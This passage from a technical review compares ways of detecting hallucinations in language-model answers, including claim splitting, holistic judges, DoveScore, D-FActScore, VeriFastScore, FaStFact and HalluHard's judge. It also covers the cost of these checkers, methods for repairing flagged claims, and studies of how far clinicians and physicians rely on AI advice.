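Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers. One answer copies the reference word for word and is labelled "supported". For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, the other answer is usually a common misconception and is labelled "unsupported". ASQA's questions are ambiguous, with a different answer for each reading, and QAMPARI's questions have lists as answers. For these two datasets, the other answer contains only the first half of the correct answers and is labelled "partially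 supported".

One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The shortened answer gives only the first date. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, answer splitting labelled this answer supported because its one claim is true, while holistic judging and reference splitting labelled it partially supported.

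The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives the average number of input and output tokens per call for Opus 4.6.

| Dataset | Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer splitting | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 336 |
| TruthfulQA | Holistic | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 365 |
| TruthfulQA | Reference splitting | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – | 327 |
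| TruthfulQA | Both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – | 431 |
| ASQA | Answer splitting | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 | 570 |
| ASQA | Holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 | 493 |
| ASQA | Reference splitting | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – | 631 |
| ASQA | Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – | 852 |
| QAMPARI | Answer splitting | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 803 |
| QAMPARI | Holistic | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 511 |
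| QAMPARI | Reference splitting | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – | 862 |
| QAMPARI | Both | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – | 1,258 |

On ASQA, the holistic judge beat answer splitting by 7.25 to 15.5 points, depending on the model, and used 65 to 81 fewer tokens per call. Reference splitting beat the holistic judge by 12.5 to 21.3 points and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Nearly all of the difference comes from the incomplete answers. Splitting an answer into claims produces no claim for anything the answer leaves out, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 46.5% when it judged holistically and 87% when it split the reference.

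On ASQA, splitting both sides was less accurate than splitting only the reference, and it used over 70% more tokens than the holistic judge. On QAMPARI, splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens than the holistic judge and achieved almost the same accuracy.

The holistic rubric mentions completeness but the main answer-splitting prompt does not, which could explain the gap between them. To test this, Zhang tried an answer-splitting prompt covering both accuracy and completeness. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt.

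On TruthfulQA, answer splitting was at least as accurate as the holistic judge with all four models, and significantly better with Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Some of this advantage may depend on having three labels. For example, one answer was that you have to drive on the right, while the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 correctly labelled the answer "unsupported" when it used splitting, but the holistic judge chose "partially supported", which counts as an error. A hallucination detector that flags everything short of "supported" would have flagged the answer with either method.

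### How the labels change the ranking

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, 20 from each dataset. The hand labels matched the constructed ones on all the TruthfulQA and QAMPARI answers but on only 11 of the 20 from ASQA. Zhang accepted the other nine, which had been constructed as partially supported. For example, one answer to a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution gives the correct date, 6 December 1865, but the reference also covers the amendment's passage through Congress.

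The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct by each set of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Answer splitting | Holistic | Reference splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

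The hand labels reverse the order for all three models. The margins between answer splitting and the holistic judge are only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts. The check is too small to show which design people in general would agree with, but it does show that nine debatable labels can turn the best design into the worst.

Another test used answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote freely to 50 ASQA questions. Reference splitting accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers, depending on the judge. Nobody had checked these answers against the reference, so some were incomplete, but a user looking for false statements would have received many unnecessary flags.

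### Whether an omission is a hallucination

By the definition used here, an omission is not a hallucination, because missing content is not a statement. A detector should therefore pass the answer that gives only the 1923 date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Answer splitting's low scores on ASQA mostly reflect a failure to detect omissions, which is a different task from detecting hallucinations.

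Reference splitting has the opposite weakness, because Zhang's prompt includes no question about content outside the reference. If an answer gave both dates for the bridge but falsely added that a lottery had paid for it, the judge could find every reference claim covered and label the answer supported. None of the constructed ASQA or QAMPARI answers contains such an addition, so the high scores are no evidence that reference splitting would catch one.

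Other researchers also measure the two faults separately. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores factual precision alongside factual recall, the extent to which an answer covers the relevant facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, combine both faults in one score but give them different weights. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, each with a list of about 15 yes-or-no checks on what a complete answer should contain. If an answer meets $M$ checks, partly meets $P$, misses $S$ and contradicts $C$, its score for one level of importance is

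$$s=\frac{M+0.5P-2C}{M+P+S+2C}.$$

On GAMUT, an answer that meets six checks and misses four scores 0.60, but one that meets six and contradicts four scores −0.14. Omissions were much more common than contradictions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. GAMUT does not penalise false statements on points that its checks don't cover, so it can't replace a hallucination detector.

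Some omissions produce a hallucination by removing a limit on a claim. If a source says that a drug works in adults but not in children, the statement that it works in everyone is false, and a verifier can catch the error in that one claim. A summary that accurately lists a drug's benefits but never mentions its side effects is harder to catch, because every claim in it passes. Only a separate check for completeness would find the omission.

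### True claims in the wrong order

Relations are a more serious problem for the sixth premise, because a false relation can be part of what the text says. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. A reordered version puts the outing before the violence and so suggests that Amy provoked it. Both versions produce the same list of events, and the order of the claims makes no difference to whether they are all true, but readers of a story usually take the order of the sentences as the order of events.

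To test whether checkers notice such changes, the researchers built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The degree of shuffling for $n$ events is

$$\text{ShuffleD}=\frac{\text{number of event pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

which runs from 0 for the original order to 1 for a complete reversal. The easy version of each summary reverses 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the extreme version only 5% to 15%. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the new text one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. In a manual check of 200 of these texts, nearly all had a different meaning from the original but kept the same events.

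The table shows AUROC in percent, where 50 is random guessing. AlignScore checks the text sentence by sentence, and the other three checkers use GPT-4o-mini.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (atomic claims) | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Whole text in one pass | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
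| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected when the true and false versions contain the same claims. Judging the whole text was clearly better but still unreliable. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better in one pass. But a better verifier would not help FActScore as long as the claims leave out the order.

DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It sorts a text's facts into events and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and verifies each one. It then arranges the supported events twice, once in the order given by the source and once in the order given by the text. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the degree of shuffling between the two lists. If $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the supported shares of events and descriptions, and $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, then

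$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D.$$

Suppose a text has six events and two descriptions, all supported, but 40% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70, while its FActScore is 100%.

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that DoveScore beats the earlier claim-based and sentence-based methods by more than eight points. But it beats the whole-text judge by only one point on average, and does slightly worse on the extreme version. One possible reason is that its formula averages over pairs of events, which can hide one serious error, just as averaging over claims can. Ten events make 45 pairs, so a text that reverses a single pair has an order score of 44/45, or 0.98, even if that reversal puts the blame on the wrong person.

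### True claims about different people

A text can also combine true claims about several people into a biography of someone who never existed. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a biography by Llama-13b-chat that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

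Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page only. If $A_i$ is a group of claims, $C_i^*$ is its page and $A_y$ is the full list, the score is

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbb{1}[\,C_i^*\text{ supports }a\,].$$

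The researchers collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The table compares the annotators' scores with those from an automatic version of the scoring, in percent.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
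|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

In the human evaluation, Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept individual claims accurate, but it was worse at distinguishing between people. Each of its biographies read as if it were about one person but combined information about 1.7 people on average. Automatic scoring ranks the models in the same order on D-FActScore as human scoring does, but it finds a smaller drop from FActScore to D-FActScore for every model, and only about half the drop for Llama.

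Merged identities are a weaker objection to the sixth premise than reordered events. If the extractor had written "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", the claim would have failed the check on its own. The checker misinterprets the name, and good decontextualisation can correct this. D-FActScore gets the same result by restricting the evidence and leaving the claims unchanged.

### Extracting relations as claims

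A defender of decomposed checking can similarly reply that cause and order can be listed as separate claims. The sentence "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower" makes two true claims about Mars and a false one about the cause. If the extractor lists all three, the verifier can reject the false one. Chen and colleagues already do this for order in GAMUT's lists. When the steps of a process matter, they add a separate check on whether the answer gives them in the right order.

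However, people reviewed those lists, and each describes what a good answer should contain. A detector has to find the relations in whatever text it receives. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three existing claim-based checkers keep these relations, using 1,080 long answers from GPT-4o. Annotators marked 5,706 statements in which one fact causes another, is a condition for it, comes before or after it, or holds in spite of it. SAFE kept 3.2% of these relations, and VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT kept about 1% each.

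The researchers' own system checks atomic claims as usual and checks relations separately. GPT-4o decides whether a sentence contains one of the four relations. If it does, the system runs a web search, and five language models vote on whether the relation holds. The system found 80.5% of the relations, so extracting them seems largely solvable when the text states them openly.

Judging the relations was harder. When the system identified the type of relation correctly, its verdict was right 73.7% of the time. But 4,429 of the 5,706 relations are false, because the researchers told GPT-4o to write faulty ones, so a checker that called every relation false would be right about 78% of the time on the full set. The system gave the answers an average score of 59, compared with 89 to 93 from the three other checkers, and Xie and colleagues describe this as a more faithful assessment. A lower score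 is plausible with that many false relations, but the 73.7% accuracy does not show that the five models can tell valid relations from invalid ones.

Ordinary checkers may also lose relations less often than the artificial answers suggest. On 50 real political statements, chosen because they depend on a relation, the three checkers kept the relation in 22% to 52% of cases, while the new system kept it in 94%.

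Two other approaches take relations into account. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the model list seven kinds of relation, including comparison, negation and who said what, before it splits a sentence. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) extracts relations such as "cause" and "prevent" from both the claim and the evidence, and compares them using rules. The evidence supports the claim if it connects the same events by the same relation, and conflicts with it if the relation is the opposite.

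All these methods work best when a word such as "because" marks the relation. Xie and colleagues' system treated a sentence as two separate facts when it said that ocean acidification had accelerated coral bleaching and that "meanwhile" reef fish had declined, but annotators read it as a causal claim. The MontageLie texts are harder still because GPT-4o-mini was told to avoid unnecessary linking phrases, so there is often no word marking the false order.

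An extractor could add a claim about the relation between every pair of events, but for a text with ten claims, one per event, that would mean 45 more claims. If the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another, the additions would raise the any-claim rule's false-alarm rate from 9.6% to about 42%. The extractor could instead add one claim that restates the whole text. The sixth premise would then be true, but checking that claim would be end-to-end checking.

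### The missing criterion for a safe split

Ideally, a developer could prove in advance that a way of splitting a text loses nothing. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, surveyed 121 works on logic, automated proof and related techniques that could apply to fact-checking. They found no criterion under which splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth, and list this as an open problem. They suggest stating the property in natural logic, which works directly on the wording of sentences, and then testing existing extractors against it.

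The finding applies only to the works they collected, up to the end of August 2026, by following citations from an initial set. They point out that such a search can't prove that no criterion exists. Eliav and colleagues require the sub-claims to keep the original meaning, but this requirement includes no way to prove that an extractor meets it.

A criterion would also have to cover true sentences that split into false claims, such as the one about the three continents around the Arctic Ocean. The sixth premise can therefore also fail when a text is faithful but some of the claims split from it do not pass.

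Splitting a text into claims could lose what the text implies, even if the split preserved truth. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives examples of conclusions that follow logically from a true premise but still mislead. If a bridge opened in 1932, the claim that it opened in 1932 or 1933 is true, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the year is uncertain. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a limit on formal methods. To catch such cases, a checker would need to model what readers infer. D-FActScore does this in a small way when it groups claims by the person a reader would think they describe.

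## Cost, locating errors, and single-pass alternatives

A list of checked claims can be useful even when it doesn't make the final verdict more accurate, because it identifies which statement failed. A program can then repair that statement, or a person can review it first. Many systems that produce these lists need dozens of model calls and searches to check one answer, but some newer ones need only one call.

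### Counting calls and searches

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical answer as having 14 sentences and 23 claims. The table gives the number of calls and searches for an answer with $N$ sentences and $n$ claims, and for this typical answer.

| Design | Model calls | Searches | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, source supplied | 1 | 0 | 1 call |
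| CLATTER, source supplied | 1 | 0 | 1 call |
| One extraction call, then one call per claim, source supplied | $1+n$ | 0 | 24 calls |
| VeriScore | $N+n$ | $n$ | 37 calls, 23 searches |
| SAFE | $N+8n$ | $5n$ | 198 calls, 115 searches |
| VeriFastScore | 1 | $N$ | 1 call, 14 searches |

SAFE makes eight calls for each claim that passes its relevance check: one to add context, one to check relevance, five to write search queries and one to judge the claim.

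When the source is supplied, most of the tokens used in claim-by-claim checking come from rereading the same text. For a 4,000-token source, a 300-token answer and 23 claims of 15 tokens each, an end-to-end judge reads about 4,300 tokens, while a verifier that receives the full source with each claim reads about 92,000. Giving the verifier only a 500-token passage per claim cuts this to about 12,000, but the system then has to find the right passage.

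At the price Rajendhran and colleagues use, 75 cents per thousand searches, the searches for one answer cost 1.7 cents with VeriScore, which makes 23, and 1.1 cents with VeriFastScore, which makes 14. For a million answers, the difference is $6,750.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. HallDetect makes up to 310 comparisons per text, but it makes them with a small classifier. The single-call judges that Zhang compared used from 10% fewer to 2.5 times as many tokens when they listed claims. Masimov and colleagues gave extraction and verification to a model that cost about a twentieth as much as the one writing the answers. A run of their medical pipeline read about 33,000 tokens on average and cost 1.65 cents. Waiting time also depends on whether a system verifies independent claims one after another or at the same time.

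### VeriFastScore

VeriFastScore is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained to do VeriScore's extraction and verification in one call. The search runs before any claims are extracted, so the system searches for each sentence of the answer and joins the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. The model reads the answer and this evidence, then writes a list of claims labelled "supported" or "unsupported", so it still decomposes the answer into claims.

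The training data consisted of about 8,900 answers, with the claims and labels VeriScore had produced for them. In the first stage, the model learned from evidence VeriScore had found by searching for each claim. The second stage mixed in evidence from sentence searches, because accuracy had dropped by about 20% when the model received only sentence-search evidence.

The table compares the output with VeriScore's. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of VeriScore's claims in each category, and the last gives the correlation between scores for individual answers.

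| Model and evidence | Same label | Different label | Claim missing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore, claim searches | 71.6 | 15.5 | 12.3 | 0.87 |
| VeriFastScore, sentence searches | 66.0 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o with three examples, sentence searches | 19.3 | 8.2 | 71.2 | 0.33 |

When the researchers averaged scores over 100 prompts to rank language models, the correlation with VeriScore was 0.94. GPT-4o did poorly without training, but it dates from 2024, so a current model might not need training.

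Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speed-up, but their average time per answer fell from 104.4 to 23.0 seconds, which is a 4.5-fold speed-up. Averaging the speed-ups of individual answers could explain the difference. Search takes more than half of the remaining time.

### Agreement with a pipeline and accuracy

A correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore shows that the model imitates VeriScore fairly well, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct. On claims that both systems found, they gave the same label about 79% of the time. Always choosing "supported" would match VeriScore's label on roughly 59% of the claims in this test set. The correlation may also overstate how well the two systems agree about truth, because the score rises with the number of claims in an answer as well as with the share that are supported.

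VeriScore itself makes mistakes. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, it captured only 56.1% of the verifiable content, and a model that imitated it perfectly would miss the rest too. When VeriFastScore disagrees with VeriScore, it is sometimes more accurate. For example, one answer said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to them, while VeriFastScore kept the correct cause.

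The first author also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore had extracted from 21 answers. None was invented, and about 8.5% had the wrong label given the evidence. Three quarters of those errors were unsupported claims that the model had labeled as supported. VeriFastScore left out claims in about 29% of the answers, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. This check is more informative about accuracy than the correlation, but it is small and doesn't compare VeriFastScore with VeriScore or an end-to-end judge.

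The researchers also trained a version that outputs only a score, without listing the claims. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data but 45% on the test data. Writing out the claims may therefore help a model learn the task, although a different score-only design might have worked better.

### FaStFact

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate verification calls but skips many of them. One call reads several sentences, or the whole answer, then lists the claims and labels each one from the model's own knowledge. The system accepts a label if it is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability. For the other claims, it searches the web, downloads whole pages and gives the verifier the most relevant passages. If one call covered the typical answer and 10 of its 23 claims needed evidence, FaStfact would make 11 calls and 10 searches.

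Skipping the search makes sense for well-known facts about the world, but a checker that skips it can't show that a particular document supports a claim. A claim accepted from memory has not passed a hallucination check as defined here.

Wan and colleagues compared five pipelines built on the same model, using a benchmark of 400 human-labeled answers. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with a penalty for having too many or too few supported claims. The average score based on the human labels was 0.792.

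| Pipeline | Average score | Gap from human score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 0.127 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 0.195 | 4,480 |

FaStFact used about a quarter of VeriScore's tokens and a ninth of SAFE's, and its average score was much closer to the human annotators' average. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. FaStFact scored biographies higher than the annotators did (0.677 compared with 0.522) and open-ended answers from another dataset lower (0.774 compared with 0.889). Across the five sources of questions, the typical gap between FaStFact's score and the annotators' was about 0.07.

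The annotators also appear to have corrected FaStFact's own claim lists instead of writing new ones, which would favour its way of splitting text. Even so, FaStFact had missed about 12% of the claims on the corrected lists. Its labels matched the annotators' for 92.9% of claims when the choices were "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant".

The number of extracted claims was closest to the human count when the model read at least 28 sentences at once, so extracting claims sentence by sentence seems to add cost without improving the list.

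### HalluHard's judge

A system can also devote more resources to the claims that are hard to check. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a judge that does this for a benchmark in which models answer questions about law, research, medicine and programming and must cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, the judge works in four steps.

1. It extracts each claim together with its citation.
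2. It searches for evidence and decides whether it has enough. If not, it writes a new query, up to a limit of five searches.
3. It downloads web pages and PDFs and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web.

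Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling the claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows the percentage of labels on which they agreed with each other, and the percentage on which each judge matched their shared labels.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0 | 84.9 |
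| SAFE | 94.0 | 81.8 |

HalluHard's judge took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much. The judge's searches for all ten answers cost 11 cents. At 75 cents per thousand searches, that would be little more than one search per claim.

The advantage in accuracy is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a set of 99 claims, which would mean HalluHard's judge was right on only about three more claims than the OpenAI model and six more than SAFE. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about a source's content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE's short search snippets lacked the relevant evidence, so reading full sources explains part of the gain. All three judges check claims separately, so the comparison provides no evidence that splitting text into claims helps.

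For programming answers, Fan and colleagues judge the whole answer instead. A function that the answer defines can look invented if the judge receives only the line that calls it.

Claim lists also allow sampling. Fan and colleagues check five random claims per answer, which limits the cost of estimating a model's hallucination rate. Sampling doesn't suit a detector meant to protect the user of a particular answer, because the false claim may not be in the sample.

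### Locating errors without separate claim checks

Verdicts on individual claims can show differences between kinds of error that a single verdict per answer would hide. On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the claims, down from 73.8%.

A one-pass checker can also locate errors if it outputs more than a verdict. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes one that returns the relevant source sentences, the location of the error, and a reason with a correction. Zhang's reference-splitting design returns lists of covered and missing claims along with the verdict, all in a single call. A developer who wants to highlight errors may not need a claim-by-claim pipeline, but should test whether the highlighted passages contain the errors.

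### Repairing the claims that fail

Once a checker has found a false claim, a system can delete it, replace it or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these options on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector first checked 2,700 whole answers and flagged 916. The system then split only those answers into claims, and a verifier flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims for repair.

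This order saves work because two thirds of the answers never reach the claim checker. It also limits repair, because the detector missed 203 answers with marked hallucinations.

In one example, a claim says that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supports only the possible 15-year sentence. Deleting the claim removes both details, while rewriting it produces "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim with source text can cause serious errors. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the ambience with a complaint about the menu.

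Three language models judged the results. The table gives percentages, some of which combine published figures.

| Repair | Text kept | Still judged to hallucinate: Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Delete | 64.3 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
| Replace with source text | 74.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewrite | 80.1 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

All three judges rank deletion first, but they are unreliable for estimating how many errors remain. Before any repair, they flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean. The rewriting option also deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims. When a rewrite fails a second check, the system tries source text, and it deletes the claim if that fails too.

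The human annotations give a more direct measure of deletion. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the annotations, deletion removed 86% of those that overlapped a marked hallucination (1,035 of 1,206) and 27% of the others (1,549 of 5,715). The system edited 83.5% of the clean answers in the flagged group, and deletion cut their length by about a quarter on average. With a stricter threshold for flagging claims, deletion would have removed 79% of the marked claims and 19% of the others.

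Masimov and colleagues tracked what happened to individual claims when their pipeline rewrote the text. The table covers 59 distinct hallucinations and 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected.

| Outcome | Hallucinations | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Turned into a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected at the end | 6 | 8 |
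| Varied between runs or search settings | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting corrected about two thirds of the hallucinations, but it weakened or spoiled at least 32 of the 75 correct claims.

Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction in hallucinated content, with errors left in 1.7% of final answers. That figure counts only errors that the verifier still rejected. They estimate from the doctor's review of accepted claims that about 450 accepted claims were also wrong (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). If rewriting did not change those claims, the total number of errors fell by roughly a third, from about 740 to about 500.

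### Whether claim verdicts help reviewers

In a randomised trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues, 356 clinicians rated their trust in treatment recommendations from an AI system. They trusted the recommendations much more when they were split into claims with links to guidelines than when they came with traditional explanations. But more trust helps only if clinicians also become better at telling right advice from wrong.

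Showing evidence beside an answer can make people accept errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When they judged that a citation supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a citation, but resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so those who already believed the advice may have been more likely to consider it supported.

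*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with a more favourable result for citations. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people given links to sources relied less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), retrieved passages and model-written explanations both helped people check answers faster than a PDF alone, but the explanations made them worse at noticing wrong answers. A reviewer may therefore benefit more from seeing a claim beside its source passage than beside the verifier's reasoning.

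None of these experiments tests whether people find more errors in a long text when given a verdict on each claim than when given a single verdict and highlighted passages. *CANDY* (2025) found that people judged Chinese news claims more accurately with a language model's help than with web search, but they were given single claims and didn't have to find errors in a longer answer.

Claim verdicts can also help decide which claims a person should review. In the cardiology study, 3 of the 11 accepted claims that the second verifier disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 undisputed ones that the doctor reviewed. At these rates, reviewing only the disputed claims, which were 4% of those accepted, would find about a third of all the errors in accepted claims, although this estimate is based on only five errors.
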